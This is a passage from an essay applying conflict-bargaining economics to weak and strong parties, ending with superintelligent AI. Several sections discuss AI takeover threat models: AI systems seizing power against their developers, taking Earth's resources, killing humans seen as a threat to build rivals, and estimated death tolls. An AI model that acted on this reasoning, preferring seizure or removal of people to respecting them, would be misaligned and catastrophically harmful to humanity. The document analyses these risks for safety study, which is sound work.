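Under the share formula, even two parties that want peace cannot both disarm, because the first to acquire a single weapon would then take everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw, because unarmed peace does sometimes occur. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. A side that does not fight then still keeps something, because it may have places to hide and the winner has to find the spoils and carry them away.

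In one of his examples, two parties contest a prize that each values at 100. Neither spends anything on arms, and each gets half. This is an equilibrium because the first unit of arms would bring in only as much as it cost. If fighting were twice as decisive, that unit would bring in twice its cost, and peace would fail. In another example, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 on fighting, while the second spends nothing and gets about 7% of the prize.

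These examples are some of the best formal support for the view that balance matters. Equal parties can live in unarmed peace and share equally, while unequal ones end in submission. But the unequal parties have equally good weapons and differ in how much they want the prize. Equality is also not enough, because force must be fairly indecisive too, and the submission that inequality produces is itself peaceful. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, also found that conflict is not inevitable, even between parties that meet only once, and that cooperation can coexist with one party dominating the other.

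Parties that arm may still avoid fighting. Hirshleifer distinguished "hot wars" from "armed peace", and Skaperdas (2006) builds on this to ask when parties will settle under the threat of force. They have reason to settle because war is wasteful and risky, and because the winner may end up with more land than it has people to work. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if fighting would destroy any part of the output, both sides do better by dividing it in proportion to their chances of winning, whether those chances are 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

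A settlement is harder to reach when the parties disagree about who would win. Baliga and Sjöström find that if both sides know the balance of power, both will accept a division in proportion to strength. This division needs no outside enforcer as long as striking first brings no advantage. If each side knows only its own strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong party will insist on a large share and a weak one has reason to pretend to be strong.

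Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. A settlement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125%. If two equal parties each believe they have a 65% chance, each demands at least 52% of the prize, and no division satisfies both.

Such disagreements may be more dangerous between equals. If the true odds are 50 to 50, each side has to overestimate its chances by only about 13 percentage points for talks to fail. If the odds are 95 to 5, the stronger side can overestimate by at most 5 points, so the weaker side would have to put its chances above 25% for talks to fail.

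Great powers can also end up in wars that neither side wants. In the 1750s the British and French governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims to it. Baliga and Sjöström cite one historian's account that neither government wanted war. But local commanders clashed, and neither side could then back down.

A large imbalance does not guarantee peace either. An easy victory destroys less and the winner loses less, so both sides gain less by settling. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, all far weaker countries. Some wars also begin because one side expects the balance to change, whether or not the two sides are evenly matched at the time.

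### Peace on unequal terms

Very unequal parties often trade, as the Muslim merchants of the Malabar coast did with Hindus and the villagers of west central Africa did with armed caravans. Trade therefore does not require a balance of force, which affects the terms of trade much more than whether trade happens.

In the 80 and 20 example, suppose the two parties have armed as before and now negotiate over the output, knowing that a fight would destroy a fifth of it. When m is 1, the weaker party can expect 19.8 units from fighting and the stronger party 24.5. Both therefore do better than war under any settlement that gives the weaker party between 19.8 and 30.8 of the 55.3 units. When m is 4, that range is 6.1 to 16 units out of 49.4.

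The range of possible peaceful deals is almost equally wide in both cases, at about 11 and 10 units. But when force is decisive, even the best deal the weaker party can get is worse for it than the worst deal it would accept when force is not decisive. An observer who knew only that the parties were at peace could not tell which case they were in.

The way the parties bargain also affects how much they arm. If they divide output according to their chances of winning, they arm as heavily as they would for war. If they instead split equally whatever they save by not fighting, each has less to gain from another weapon. For example, when two parties have 50 units each, m = 1 and fighting would destroy a fifth of output, each party's arms spending falls from 25 to about 22 and its income rises from 25 to nearly 28.

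Terms that reflect a balance of force can be unfair, because they depend on what each party could win, which may have little to do with what it contributed. When m is 1, the weaker party, with 20 units, produces nothing and takes 45% of what the other makes. If fairness means keeping what one produces, this is unfair to the stronger party. The argument that weak parties need arms to get fair terms is more convincing when force is decisive and the weak party would otherwise lose what it made.

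Hume's creatures would get nothing from any of these bargains, more because they cannot harm the stronger party in a fight than because they are certain to lose. In the earlier case, trade is worth 100 to the stronger party, the prize is worth 150 and the stronger party loses 50 by fighting. Even if it is certain to win, seizure is worth only 150 − 50 = 100, no more than trade. A party that is bound to lose can therefore still be safe if it can do enough damage first. If the stronger party loses nothing by fighting, seizure is worth the full 150, and its gain from trade would have to rise from 10 to 15 a period to match that. A weak party could protect itself by offering that much in work that no one could force it to do, a possibility Hume did not consider. Otherwise it would depend, as he thought, on the stronger party's kindness.

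## The view that trade fails when the stronger party wants land, energy or materials

A weak party may be able to protect itself by offering work that nobody can force it to do, but only if the stronger party wants work. Sometimes the stronger party wants the weaker party's land, fuel or minerals, and can use them without its help. In such cases S is large compared with g. On this view, trade protects people whose output is in demand but does little for people who only hold valuable resources.

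### Horses, land and sunlight

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one of the best-known recent versions of this argument in reply to people who expect superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than humans, to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that the theory of comparative advantage assumes every worker goes on existing, but it is not always profitable to pay a worker enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, yet some were slaughtered for glue because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as its inhabitants' labour.

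His main example is sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. A superintelligence might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, and leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to any particular stranger just because he is rich.

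A stranger could not easily earn the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit either. Arnault might get $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he can buy the same biscuit elsewhere for much less. To keep its sunlight through trade, humanity would have to use the light to make something that the superintelligence valued more than whatever the superintelligence could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humanity could do this.

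One reply is that his conclusion is right, but the horses are not a case of comparative advantage failing. In Ricardo's model each country chooses whether to trade, and one that refuses goes back to supporting itself. Horses never had this choice, since their owners decided what work they did and whether they lived. If England had conquered Portugal instead of trading with it, the conquerors would still have had reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but how well the Portuguese lived would have depended on what the conquerors wanted. Under the theory, only parties that own themselves and can safely refuse an offer are assured of a gain.

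The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered to more than 6 million. Much of the recovery probably happened because many people enjoy riding. If so, it fits the view well, because the number of horses rose once people wanted something that only a living horse can provide.

Research on mass killing gives some evidence about humans. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) uses a model of conflict to predict that such killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of revenue, labour is unproductive, society is polarised and institutions restrict how the revenue can be shared. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The combination of rich resources and unproductive labour fits this view, since the killers then gain a lucrative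 asset and lose little output.

### Why the stronger party may not buy the land

If land is worth more to the stronger party than to the weaker one, the stronger party could in principle pay the weaker one to leave. Suppose a piece of land yields the weaker party 10 a year, while the stronger party, with better methods, could get 50 from it. If force were impossible, any yearly payment between 10 and 50 would leave both better off.

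Now suppose the stronger party could seize the land at a cost equivalent to 3 a year.

| What the stronger party does | Its gain per year | Weaker party's income per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the land alone** | 0 | 10 |
| **Buys it for 20 a year** | 30 | 20 |
| **Buys it for 8 a year** | 42 | 8 |
| **Buys it for 3 a year** | 47 | 3 |
| **Seizes it** | 47 | 0 |

Seizure brings the stronger party 47 a year, so it will pay no more than 3 to avoid a fight. The weaker party would have nothing after a seizure, so in theory it does better to accept any payment. The threat of force has lowered the bargaining range from 10–50 to 0–3, where every price is too low for the weaker party to live on.

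There is plenty to go round. The land's output would rise from 10 to 50, enough to support the weaker party six times over, and the stronger party could pay 8 and keep 42. It has no reason to do so, because that is 5 a year less than it can get by force. (A party that will starve at any price on offer also has little reason to leave quietly, so seizure may cost more than a comparison of the two sides' weapons would suggest.)

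The weaker party can still survive if it earns wages as well as selling its land, for example 5 a year from work on top of 3 from the land. But the stronger party will pay those wages only if no machine can do the same work for less.

People can also lose their livelihoods without anyone using force. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than humans at everything, unless people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. In that case, the owners of AI systems might bid up its price until people could not afford fuel, electricity or even food. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that this replaces an economic argument with a political one. It adds that nearly all jobs use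 up some valuable input, and that nobody will give that input to a human if an AI system can make something better from it.

Whether rising prices hurt people depends on what they own. Suppose the weaker party rents its land for 2 a year, which leaves it with the 8 it needs. A newcomer can drive it out without force by offering the landlord 3, because the weaker party can't match that and still meet its needs. If the weaker party owns the land, the same demand could make it rich, as long as it can safely refuse to sell. Scarcity is therefore most dangerous for people who have to buy what they live on, and for owners whose property is insecure.

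### Removing people or ruling them

A stronger party can take control of land without driving the people off it. Olson's stationary bandit protects his subjects because he lives on their taxes, and he also gains by making them more productive. If he collects a third of any increase in their income, he will spend money on roads or public order until the last dollar spent raises their income by only three dollars.

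This incentive is too weak in the land example. The weaker party produces 10 a year and needs 8, so a ruler could collect at most 2. If ruling cost as much as seizure (3 a year), ruling would lose money, while clearing the land would bring in 47. If the revenue-maximizing tax rate were one-half, the people would have to produce more than 100 a year before ruling them brought in more than removing them.

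The choice changes if the stronger party cannot work the land itself. A warlord with soldiers but no farmers would gain nothing from an empty valley, so he does better by taxing the people who live there. His decision depends on whether he can collect more from them than the land would yield without them. If settlers or machines arrive that can do the work, a ruler who once protected his subjects may evict them. Olson notes that an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because no independent court can hold him to them.

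Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have behaved much like Olson's bandits. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, examined how these groups responded when demand for two minerals rose. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the coltan mines, where they offered protection and charged customs duties. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where people spent their gold income, and charged taxes and fees for permission to mine. People were better off with a settled armed group than without one. The minerals were an asset, but the groups depended on local people to dig them up.

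Ruling also becomes less attractive if the ruler expects to lose control soon. In 2009 the Congolese army drove a Rwandan rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels moved into the nearby forest and raided the same villages for the next four to five years. The yearly likelihood of kidnappings in a targeted village rose by 24 percentage points, of rape by 18 and of plundering by 10. The villages paid less tax, though, about $10,600 a year each instead of $17,900, and paid it informally to state officers.

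Revenge doesn't seem to explain the raids. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were stationed and used informants to locate valuables. Other rebel groups in the region, which the operation had not targeted, showed no similar increase in attacks. One villager told the researchers that armed groups without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

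The Congolese evidence supports Olson's claim that a ruler with a longer time horizon treats people better, but only where the people produce the revenue. When the land would yield more without them, a ruler with a longer time horizon has more reason to remove them.

### When seizing the asset would not pay

One reply to this view is that fighting may destroy what the stronger party wants. If a war would permanently ruin a tenth of the land's yield, the cost of seizure would rise from 3 a year to 8. The stronger party would then be willing to pay 8, just enough for the weaker party to live on. For this to work, the asset has to be fragile and the war long or violent enough to damage it. Irrigation canals and oil wells are easy to wreck, but sunlight is not, and a very strong attacker may win before it does much damage. (The weaker party might also threaten to wreck the asset itself.)

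The stronger party may also have cheaper sources elsewhere, but these protect the weaker party only if the stronger one does not want the weaker party's resources as well. Suppose equally good empty land is available at a cost of 1 a year. The stronger party will take that first, but if it can farm both pieces of land, it still gains 47 a year by seizing the occupied one afterwards. The weaker party stays safe only if the stronger one runs out of uses for more land, or of the means to work it. Many people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone point to the vast energy and matter in the rest of the solar system, and their argument depends on the same condition.

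Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences would stop wanting more. He argues that AI companies profit from systems that keep working at hard problems, so a company that built an unambitious system would go on to build a more ambitious one. This prediction about what developers will build could be wrong about any particular system, but a single ambitious system may be enough to use up what the others leave if nobody restrains it.

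Earth might also be a convenient source of these resources. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI system would start out on Earth. It could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into space probes. Sparing Earth would delay the AI's expansion, and during the delay some distant galaxies would move out of reach forever.

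A more optimistic reply is that a capable party can relieve its own shortage. One reader, commenting on *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, suggests that the law could reserve enough energy and computing power for humans. AI systems would keep finding new energy sources and building faster computers, so the human share would be a shrinking part of the total.

This requires supply to grow faster than the AI systems' demand. Inventions can also make the weaker party's assets more tempting. If the stronger party learns to double crop yields, it needs less land for the same harvest, but the weaker party's land is worth 100 a year to it instead of 50. The suggestion also depends on someone being able to enforce the law.

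### Whether slight concern would be enough

The stronger party might spare the weaker one because it cares a little. In the land example, a little is not enough, because the stronger party would pay 8 a year instead of seizing the land only if it valued the weaker party's survival at 5 a year or more, a tenth of what the land yields. The sunlight example is much more favourable to the weaker party, because sparing it would cost the superintelligence only a tiny fraction of its income.

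Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* applies this reasoning to AI systems that have seized power against their developers' intentions. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for them to spare people. The systems might have picked up this preference in training, or other powerful beings might offer them something in return for sparing humanity.

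The notes give about a 70% chance that the systems have at least some slight motivation of this kind and that it is enough to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. After allowing for other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover itself, the notes estimate a 25% chance of human extinction after such a takeover and an expected death toll of about half of all people. The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one person's judgement.

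Even if the stronger party cared enough to keep people alive, it might still take their land. In the land example, the weaker party needs four-fifths of the land to feed itself. The stronger party would give up 40 a year by leaving it that much, but only 8 a year by taking all the land and handing back food. Similarly, Redwood Research says a slightly concerned AI system might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter.

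Slight concern for people could also fail to protect them for reasons that have little to do with its strength. An impatient system might strongly want to avoid even a month's delay. Systems racing each other for resources might fear falling behind if they slowed down to protect people. A system might also never get round to such a minor priority, just as people and organisations often fail to do things they mildly favour, even when those things would take little effort.

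Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the system would have this concern for people at all. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That would be trivial for a system that could harvest stars, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the system would have to prefer supplying people to everything else it could do with that power. Most people could easily afford to keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, but they don't. Arnault has given large sums to charity, but someone who needs $77 from him is still unlikely to get it, because he has billions of other ways to spend it.

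Concern for humans may also take a form that humans would not want. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a hypothetical system that wants people to get what they want and grants every wish that uses few enough resources. Humanity dies out the first time someone wishes for its destruction. The argument from slight concern works only if the system cares about these particular people, in roughly the way they would choose, and the fact that helping them would take few resources does not make such concern more likely.

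Sparing the weaker party may take more resources if that party is dangerous. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans left alive might try to build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. Critics reply that even several AI guards for each human would use almost none of the system's resources.

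John Clark Levin thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth, because they would fight back. He therefore thinks a takeover is more likely to kill either relatively few people or everyone. If he is right, the ability to resist could work against the weaker party. It makes seizure harder, but it also makes survivors a threat, and a stronger party that cares only slightly about them might kill them for that reason.

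## The view that agreed and enforced boundaries can replace force

Most people could not fight off a determined burglar. They keep their belongings because there is a boundary, an agreed limit on what others may use or interfere with, and because a burglar can expect trouble from neighbours and police. Some people hope similar arrangements could protect a weak party from a much stronger one, even where there are no police. In the formula, such arrangements raise C, the cost of seizure. They work only if the parties prefer some boundary to a fight and something makes them respect it afterwards.

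### The bargaining range

War destroys some of what the parties are fighting over, so both can gain by agreeing to divide it instead. Suppose two parties dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from fighting. Both do at least as well under any division that gives each at least 40. Each party's share can therefore be anywhere from 40 to 60, and the width of that range equals the 20 that war would have destroyed.

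If the stronger party would win nine times in ten, it expects 72 from fighting and the weaker party expects 8. That still leaves 20 to bargain over.

| Stronger party's chance of winning | Stronger party expects from war | Weaker party expects from war | Weaker party's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| **90%** | 72 | 8 | 8 to 28 |
| **99%** | 79.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
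| **100%** | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |

Unequal power changes the terms of a settlement, but both sides can still gain from one. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* gives the general result that as long as war is costly, some settlements are better for both sides than fighting, whatever each side's chance of winning.

The most the weaker party can get from a deal equals its chance of winning a war plus the loss that the war would inflict on the stronger party. If the total at stake is 100, the weaker party has a 10% chance of winning, and the stronger party would lose 18 in a war, that limit is 10 + 18 = 28. Damage that falls only on the weaker party does not raise the limit, but it makes the weaker party willing to accept less.

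The range is therefore narrower when war would destroy less, and lopsided wars often destroy less. If a war at 90 to 10 would destroy only 5% of the territory, the two sides expect 85.5 and 9.5, and the weaker party can get at most 14.5. If the war would destroy nothing, the range shrinks to a single point.

Some disputed things are also hard to divide. Baliga and Sjöström cite an argument that compromise over sacred places is impossible because each side accepts only complete victory. Payments can sometimes solve this problem, as when Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

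The advantage of a surprise attack can also eliminate the range of boundaries that hold. Suppose two evenly matched sides each have a 60% chance of winning if they strike first. Each then expects 48 from attacking first, so only boundaries between 48 and 52 hold without an outside enforcer. If striking first raises the chance to 65%, each expects 52, and at every boundary at least one side expects to do better by attacking.

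### The distribution under anarchy

In 1974, the economists Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer analysed how property would be distributed if nobody had any rights. James Buchanan used the idea in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), in a chapter available on Econlib as *Constitutional Contract*. He imagines two people on an island who each divide their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. They reach an equilibrium that Buchanan, following Bush, calls the "natural distribution". Each person then knows roughly what they can expect without an agreement, and will reject any agreement that offers less.

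Both agents would be better off if they spent less effort on guarding and stealing, so the most basic contract between them is an agreement to disarm partially. Neither has to accept that the other deserves what it holds.

An obvious boundary is that each person keeps what they produce, which John Locke defended as a natural right. Buchanan argues that unequal people bargaining with each other have no special reason to settle on this boundary. Someone who is bad at farming and good at stealing may live better under anarchy than on their own crops, and will agree to stop stealing only if given something in return. In the contest between parties with 80 and 20 units, for example, the weaker one got 24.7 when m was 1, so it would have to receive at least 4.7 units on top of the 20 it could produce itself.

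When the strong can seize nearly everything, the same reasoning leads to much worse terms for the weak. Buchanan says the disarmament contract may then resemble slavery. The weak agree to produce goods for the strong, and in return they keep a little more than bare subsistence, which they might not get under anarchy. He also allows that some people may be strong enough to eliminate the others, which would leave nobody to make a contract with. Even if both sides agree to a boundary and respect it, the weaker one may be little better off than it would have been under attack.

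### Coase on secure rights

Once rights are secure, people can trade them. Ronald Coase explained the consequences in his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* with the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose grazing a strip of land is worth 50 a year to the rancher, while the crops on it are worth 30 to the farmer. If the farmer has the right to keep the cattle out, the rancher can buy permission for between 30 and 50. If the rancher has the right to graze, the farmer would pay at most 30 to stop it, so the rancher will refuse. The cattle graze either way, and the law determines only whether the rancher has to pay. This result holds only if bargaining costs little, and Coase stressed that it often costs a good deal.

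A stronger party that can make better use of land may therefore be able to buy it. In the earlier land example, the stronger party gains 47 a year by seizing the land and 30 by buying it for 20. It would prefer to buy only if a court or coalition imposed a penalty of more than 17 a year for seizure. In general, the penalty has to exceed the purchase price minus what seizure already costs the stronger party.

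If the stronger party can buy the land at a fixed price, the penalty needed to deter seizure does not depend on how much it can produce there. If it learns to produce 100 a year instead of 50, buying and seizing the land both become more profitable by 50. If the weaker party cannot or will not sell, the penalty has to cover the whole gain from seizure, which rises from 47 to 97. Tradable rights are therefore easier to protect from an increasingly productive neighbour than rights that cannot be sold, although owners may ask for more as their land becomes more valuable.

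Coase could assume that courts would enforce rights. Without courts, the stronger party in this example will pay no more than 3. Coase explains what people can do with secure rights, but not how a weak party gets them.

### How boundaries hold

Some boundaries hold without a court. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith studied contests between animals over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 40 points and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 100. Under the strategy he called "bourgeois", an animal fights if it got there first and retreats if it is the intruder. If every animal follows this rule and is the owner half the time, each averages 20 points per contest.

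An animal that always fights does worse among animals that follow the convention. As an owner, it keeps the territory unopposed and gets 40. As an intruder, it has an even chance of winning 40 or losing 100, an average of −30. Its average over both roles is only 5, so the convention is stable even if the owner is no stronger than the intruder and has no better claim to the territory.

A large difference in strength can break the convention. In this example, an intruder gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above about 71%. The convention also relies on owners to fight back, though a weak owner facing a determined intruder would do better to leave.

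The parties also have to settle on one of the many boundaries in the bargaining range. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone, such as a river or an existing line on a map. Buchanan likewise expects a first agreement to be something simple, such as a ban on all theft, rather than a finely calculated limit. International borders provide some evidence for this. The political scientists David Carter and Hein Goemans reported in 2011 that new borders led to fewer disputes when they followed older administrative lines.

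A clear line also makes trespass easier to recognise. Before their war of October 1962, China and India moved troops into frontier regions where they had never jointly marked the border. Baliga and Sjöström quote one scholar's view that clashes were therefore bound to occur.

Even when a boundary exists, each party may try to move it by occupying ground and making its own retreat too humiliating to consider. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, war breaks out if both sides succeed in doing this. If both try and each attempt succeeds half the time, they fight in a quarter of cases. Raising the losses from war can make war more likely in this model, because each side expects larger concessions and so has more reason to try. Raising C therefore protects a boundary only if it doesn't also encourage these attempts.

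Small steps can help parties that do not trust each other. In Schelling's example, two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, but paying in small instalments lets each test the other at little risk.

Suppose two parties each hold goods that they value at 100 and the other values at 150. In every round, each hands over a quarter of what it has left. A party that cheats in the first round by handing over nothing saves 25, but it loses the chance to exchange the remaining 75, which would have gained it 37.5. These proportions stay the same in later rounds, so patient parties have a reason to continue. After ten rounds they have exchanged about 94% of their goods. If they instead agreed on ten equal instalments, each would have a reason to cheat on the last one. Expecting that, each would also cheat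 on the ninth, and so on back to the first.

A stronger party can encroach on a boundary gradually, for instance by moving a fence one metre a year. No single metre is worth a fight to the weaker party, but the metres may add up to the whole field. The weaker party can reduce this risk by treating any move of the fence as a breach, but its threat to fight over one metre may not be believable.

Monitoring makes penalties more effective. In the first section's example, cheaper weapons raised the value of seizure to 115, compared with 100 for trade, so the expected penalty has to be at least 15 to prevent an attack. A penalty of 15 is enough if every attack is punished, but it has to be 150 if only one attack in ten is. Monitoring can also make surprise attacks harder, which widens the range of boundaries that hold without an enforcer. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a country can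 show by not mobilising that it does not plan to attack, but only if its rival can see its army.

Someone must also be willing to punish those who break an agreement. Buchanan notes that when only two people make an agreement, each can expect retaliation for breaking it. In a community of a hundred, most people have no direct interest in punishing a thief who robbed somebody else. They may therefore appoint an outside enforcer, much as two boys playing marbles might ask a third person to referee. States can form a defensive alliance instead, though an alliance strong enough to stop an aggressor may itself start attacking others.

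### Evidence from disputed borders

International trade provides some evidence that agreed boundaries benefit both sides. Simmons (2005), in *Rules Over Real Estate*, argues that settled borders make property rights more secure and government policy more predictable, which lowers the cost of doing business across them. Traders near a disputed border may face hostile customs officers or sudden closures, and investors may not know whose laws will apply.

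Simmons's related working paper, *Trade and Territorial Conflict*, tests the argument on 36 pairs of Latin American countries from 1967 to 2000, all but one of them neighbours. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. It also controls for fixed differences between pairs, such as mountains or rivers, so the estimate comes mainly from changes within each pair when a dispute began or ended.

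Simmons estimates that a territorial dispute reduced trade between two countries by about 36% a year. The estimate rises to around 40% when the analysis controls for the countries' general openness to trade. Military threats and clashes had no significant effect of their own, and controlling for them did not weaken the effect of territorial disputes, although there were few clashes in the period. Argentina and Chile lost an estimated total of more than $9 billion in trade before they settled their dispute in 1995.

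These estimates may overstate the effect. Only seven pairs settled a dispute during the period, six of them between 1992 and 1998, when much of the region was opening to trade. Governments have often signed commercial treaties and border settlements at about the same time, so some of the estimated effect may come from the treaties rather than the border. When Simmons estimated the effect separately for eight five-year periods from 1960 to 2000, it was negative in five and positive in three.

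The desire for trade can also lead governments to settle border disputes. Simmons reports that leaders in Peru and Ecuador saw regional economic integration as a reason to end theirs. *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (2026) lets both borders and trade change over the long run. In this model, cheaper trade leads to smaller states, which trade less with each other, and this partly offsets the direct benefit of lower trade costs. Because trade can also affect borders, a correlation between settled borders and trade is hard to interpret, even if settling borders does increase trade.

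The study does not test whether the effect depends on the difference in strength between neighbours, though its cases include very unequal pairs, such as Brazil and Uruguay. Trade between these two averaged about $396 million a year during their dispute and $1,551 million after they settled it, but in the model, the settlement accounts for only part of that increase.

Even a settled border can hinder trade. Simmons cites a study that found that trade between Canadian provinces in 1990 was almost 22 times as large as comparable trade between Canada and the United States, which have long been on good terms. War makes borders a much greater obstacle. *How War Distorts International Trade* (2026), which examines Europe after the Russia-Ukraine conflict, notes that border regions often thrive in peacetime but become barriers or front lines in war.

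### Critch on boundaries between agents

States can mark a border on a map, but an AI system would need to know what counts as a boundary in many other situations. The AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of essays on this problem in 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, an overview of work on the idea, gives his definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include cell membranes, human skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders.

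Many bargaining models assume that each party has a fixed fallback, meaning what it will have if talks fail. For example, someone can refuse a bad offer for their car because they have a safe home to return to. Critch points out that the other party may be able to damage that fallback or threaten to, and suggests that existing boundaries could determine which fallbacks bargainers should treat as fixed. In the example with odds of 90 to 10, the weaker party's fallback would then be whatever it could produce undisturbed on its own side of the boundary, instead of the 8 it expects from war.

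To make the idea precise, he divides the world at each time t into four parts: the inside of the system (V), the outgoing part of its boundary through which it acts (A), the incoming part through which it perceives (P), and the environment (E). A perfect boundary lets the environment affect the inside only through perception, and lets the inside affect the environment only through action. Critch calls one kind of departure from this infiltration:

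I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Infiltration is how much the environment helps an observer predict the system's next internal state and action when the observer already knows the system's current internal state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure for effects that leak outward. Both are zero for a perfect boundary.

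Surgery on an unconscious patient would count as infiltration because it changes the body without going through the patient's senses. But in Critch's account, a crossing still respects a boundary if it fits with how the system itself decides to open up. Two single-celled paramecia may both open their membranes to exchange DNA, for example, and a patient may consent to surgery.

Critch speculates that this kind of boundary could become a focal point for very different agents, because an observer could in principle measure flows of information, while preferences are harder to observe. Even if he is right, low infiltration would not guarantee fair treatment. A spoken threat reaches its victim through the ears, just as an offer of trade does, so measuring infiltration is not enough to distinguish extortion from trade.

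David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, wants to use such boundaries as a minimal safety test. Developers would confine a very capable AI system and use one of its plans only if they could verify that the plan would not violate human boundaries. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he thinks the test could cover violence and pandemics without a full theory of ethics. It would not cover cancer, which develops inside the body's boundary.

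One commenter on the overview objects that an AI system could respect every boundary and still let humanity die. It might take over the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop working. The author replies that this would be a kind of theft if the system had promised to support people. That answer relies on a rule about keeping promises, which Critch's measure of infiltration does not provide.

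The mathematics is also in doubt, because agents move and replace their parts, which makes it hard to say in advance which features of the world belong to the boundary. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports that Demski, another AI researcher, knew of no framework that worked but saw no fundamental reason one could not exist. Demski later stopped endorsing the criticism in its original form, and three other researchers told the post's author that they disagreed with it.

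Once defined, boundaries would still need to be enforced. The computer scientist Mark Miller works on a method of computer security that limits each program to the resources it has permission to use, and cryptography can enforce these limits. Encryption can keep a file private from someone with a far larger army, as long as that person cannot break the code or force anyone to hand over the key, but it cannot protect land or sunlight in this way.

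### The realist objection

Realists, who explain relations between states mainly in terms of power and security, doubt that agreements do much by themselves. They think a border reflects what each side could win or defend, and will move when the balance of power shifts. Simmons quotes the political scientists Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl, who describe territorial disputes as primarily zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

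She argues that this view leaves much unexplained. Disputes have affected fewer than a third of international borders since the Second World War. Violence accounted for 33% of territorial changes before that war and 16% afterwards. A realist can answer that countries often give up territory peacefully because they know they would lose a war. So the figures show that disputes often end without fighting, but not that force had no influence on the terms.

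The bargaining range helps to separate the two claims. At odds of 90 to 10, the balance of force limits the weaker party to between 8 and 28. Custom, bargaining skill or a focal point can determine the boundary within those limits, and the weaker party gets more than three times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. An agreement also saves the 20 that a war would destroy, and makes it safer to trade and invest.

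Enforcement also allows deals that the two parties' own strength would not support. The weaker party in the land example can get 20 a year for its land only if someone makes seizure cost another 17. The stronger party may want enforcement too. Villagers in west central Africa produced little when they expected caravans to rob them. If a caravan could have made itself liable to punishment for robbery, the villagers would have had more reason to gather rubber, and the caravan could have earned more by trading.

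But enforcement needs someone able to punish the stronger party. Buchanan sees no obvious way to restrain an enforcer with that much power, and agrees with Hobbes that people who appoint one give up their independence. International institutions also depend on earlier agreements about territory. Simmons and Goemans (2021), in *Borders, International Relations Built on Borders*, describe an older order of sovereign states and borders that is in tension with the more universal aims of the liberal international order.

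Realists are therefore right that an enforced boundary usually has force behind it, but that force does not have to belong to the weaker party. It can come from a coalition whose members are each too weak to resist alone. The coalition protects them only while its members are willing to act and strong enough together, and a party that is still growing may become stronger than all of them combined. It would then respect a boundary only if doing so was worth more to it than fighting. Suppose it were certain to win a war that would destroy 20 of 100 units of territory. It could get 80 by fighting, so the others could hold at most 20 under any boundary it would respect.

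## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

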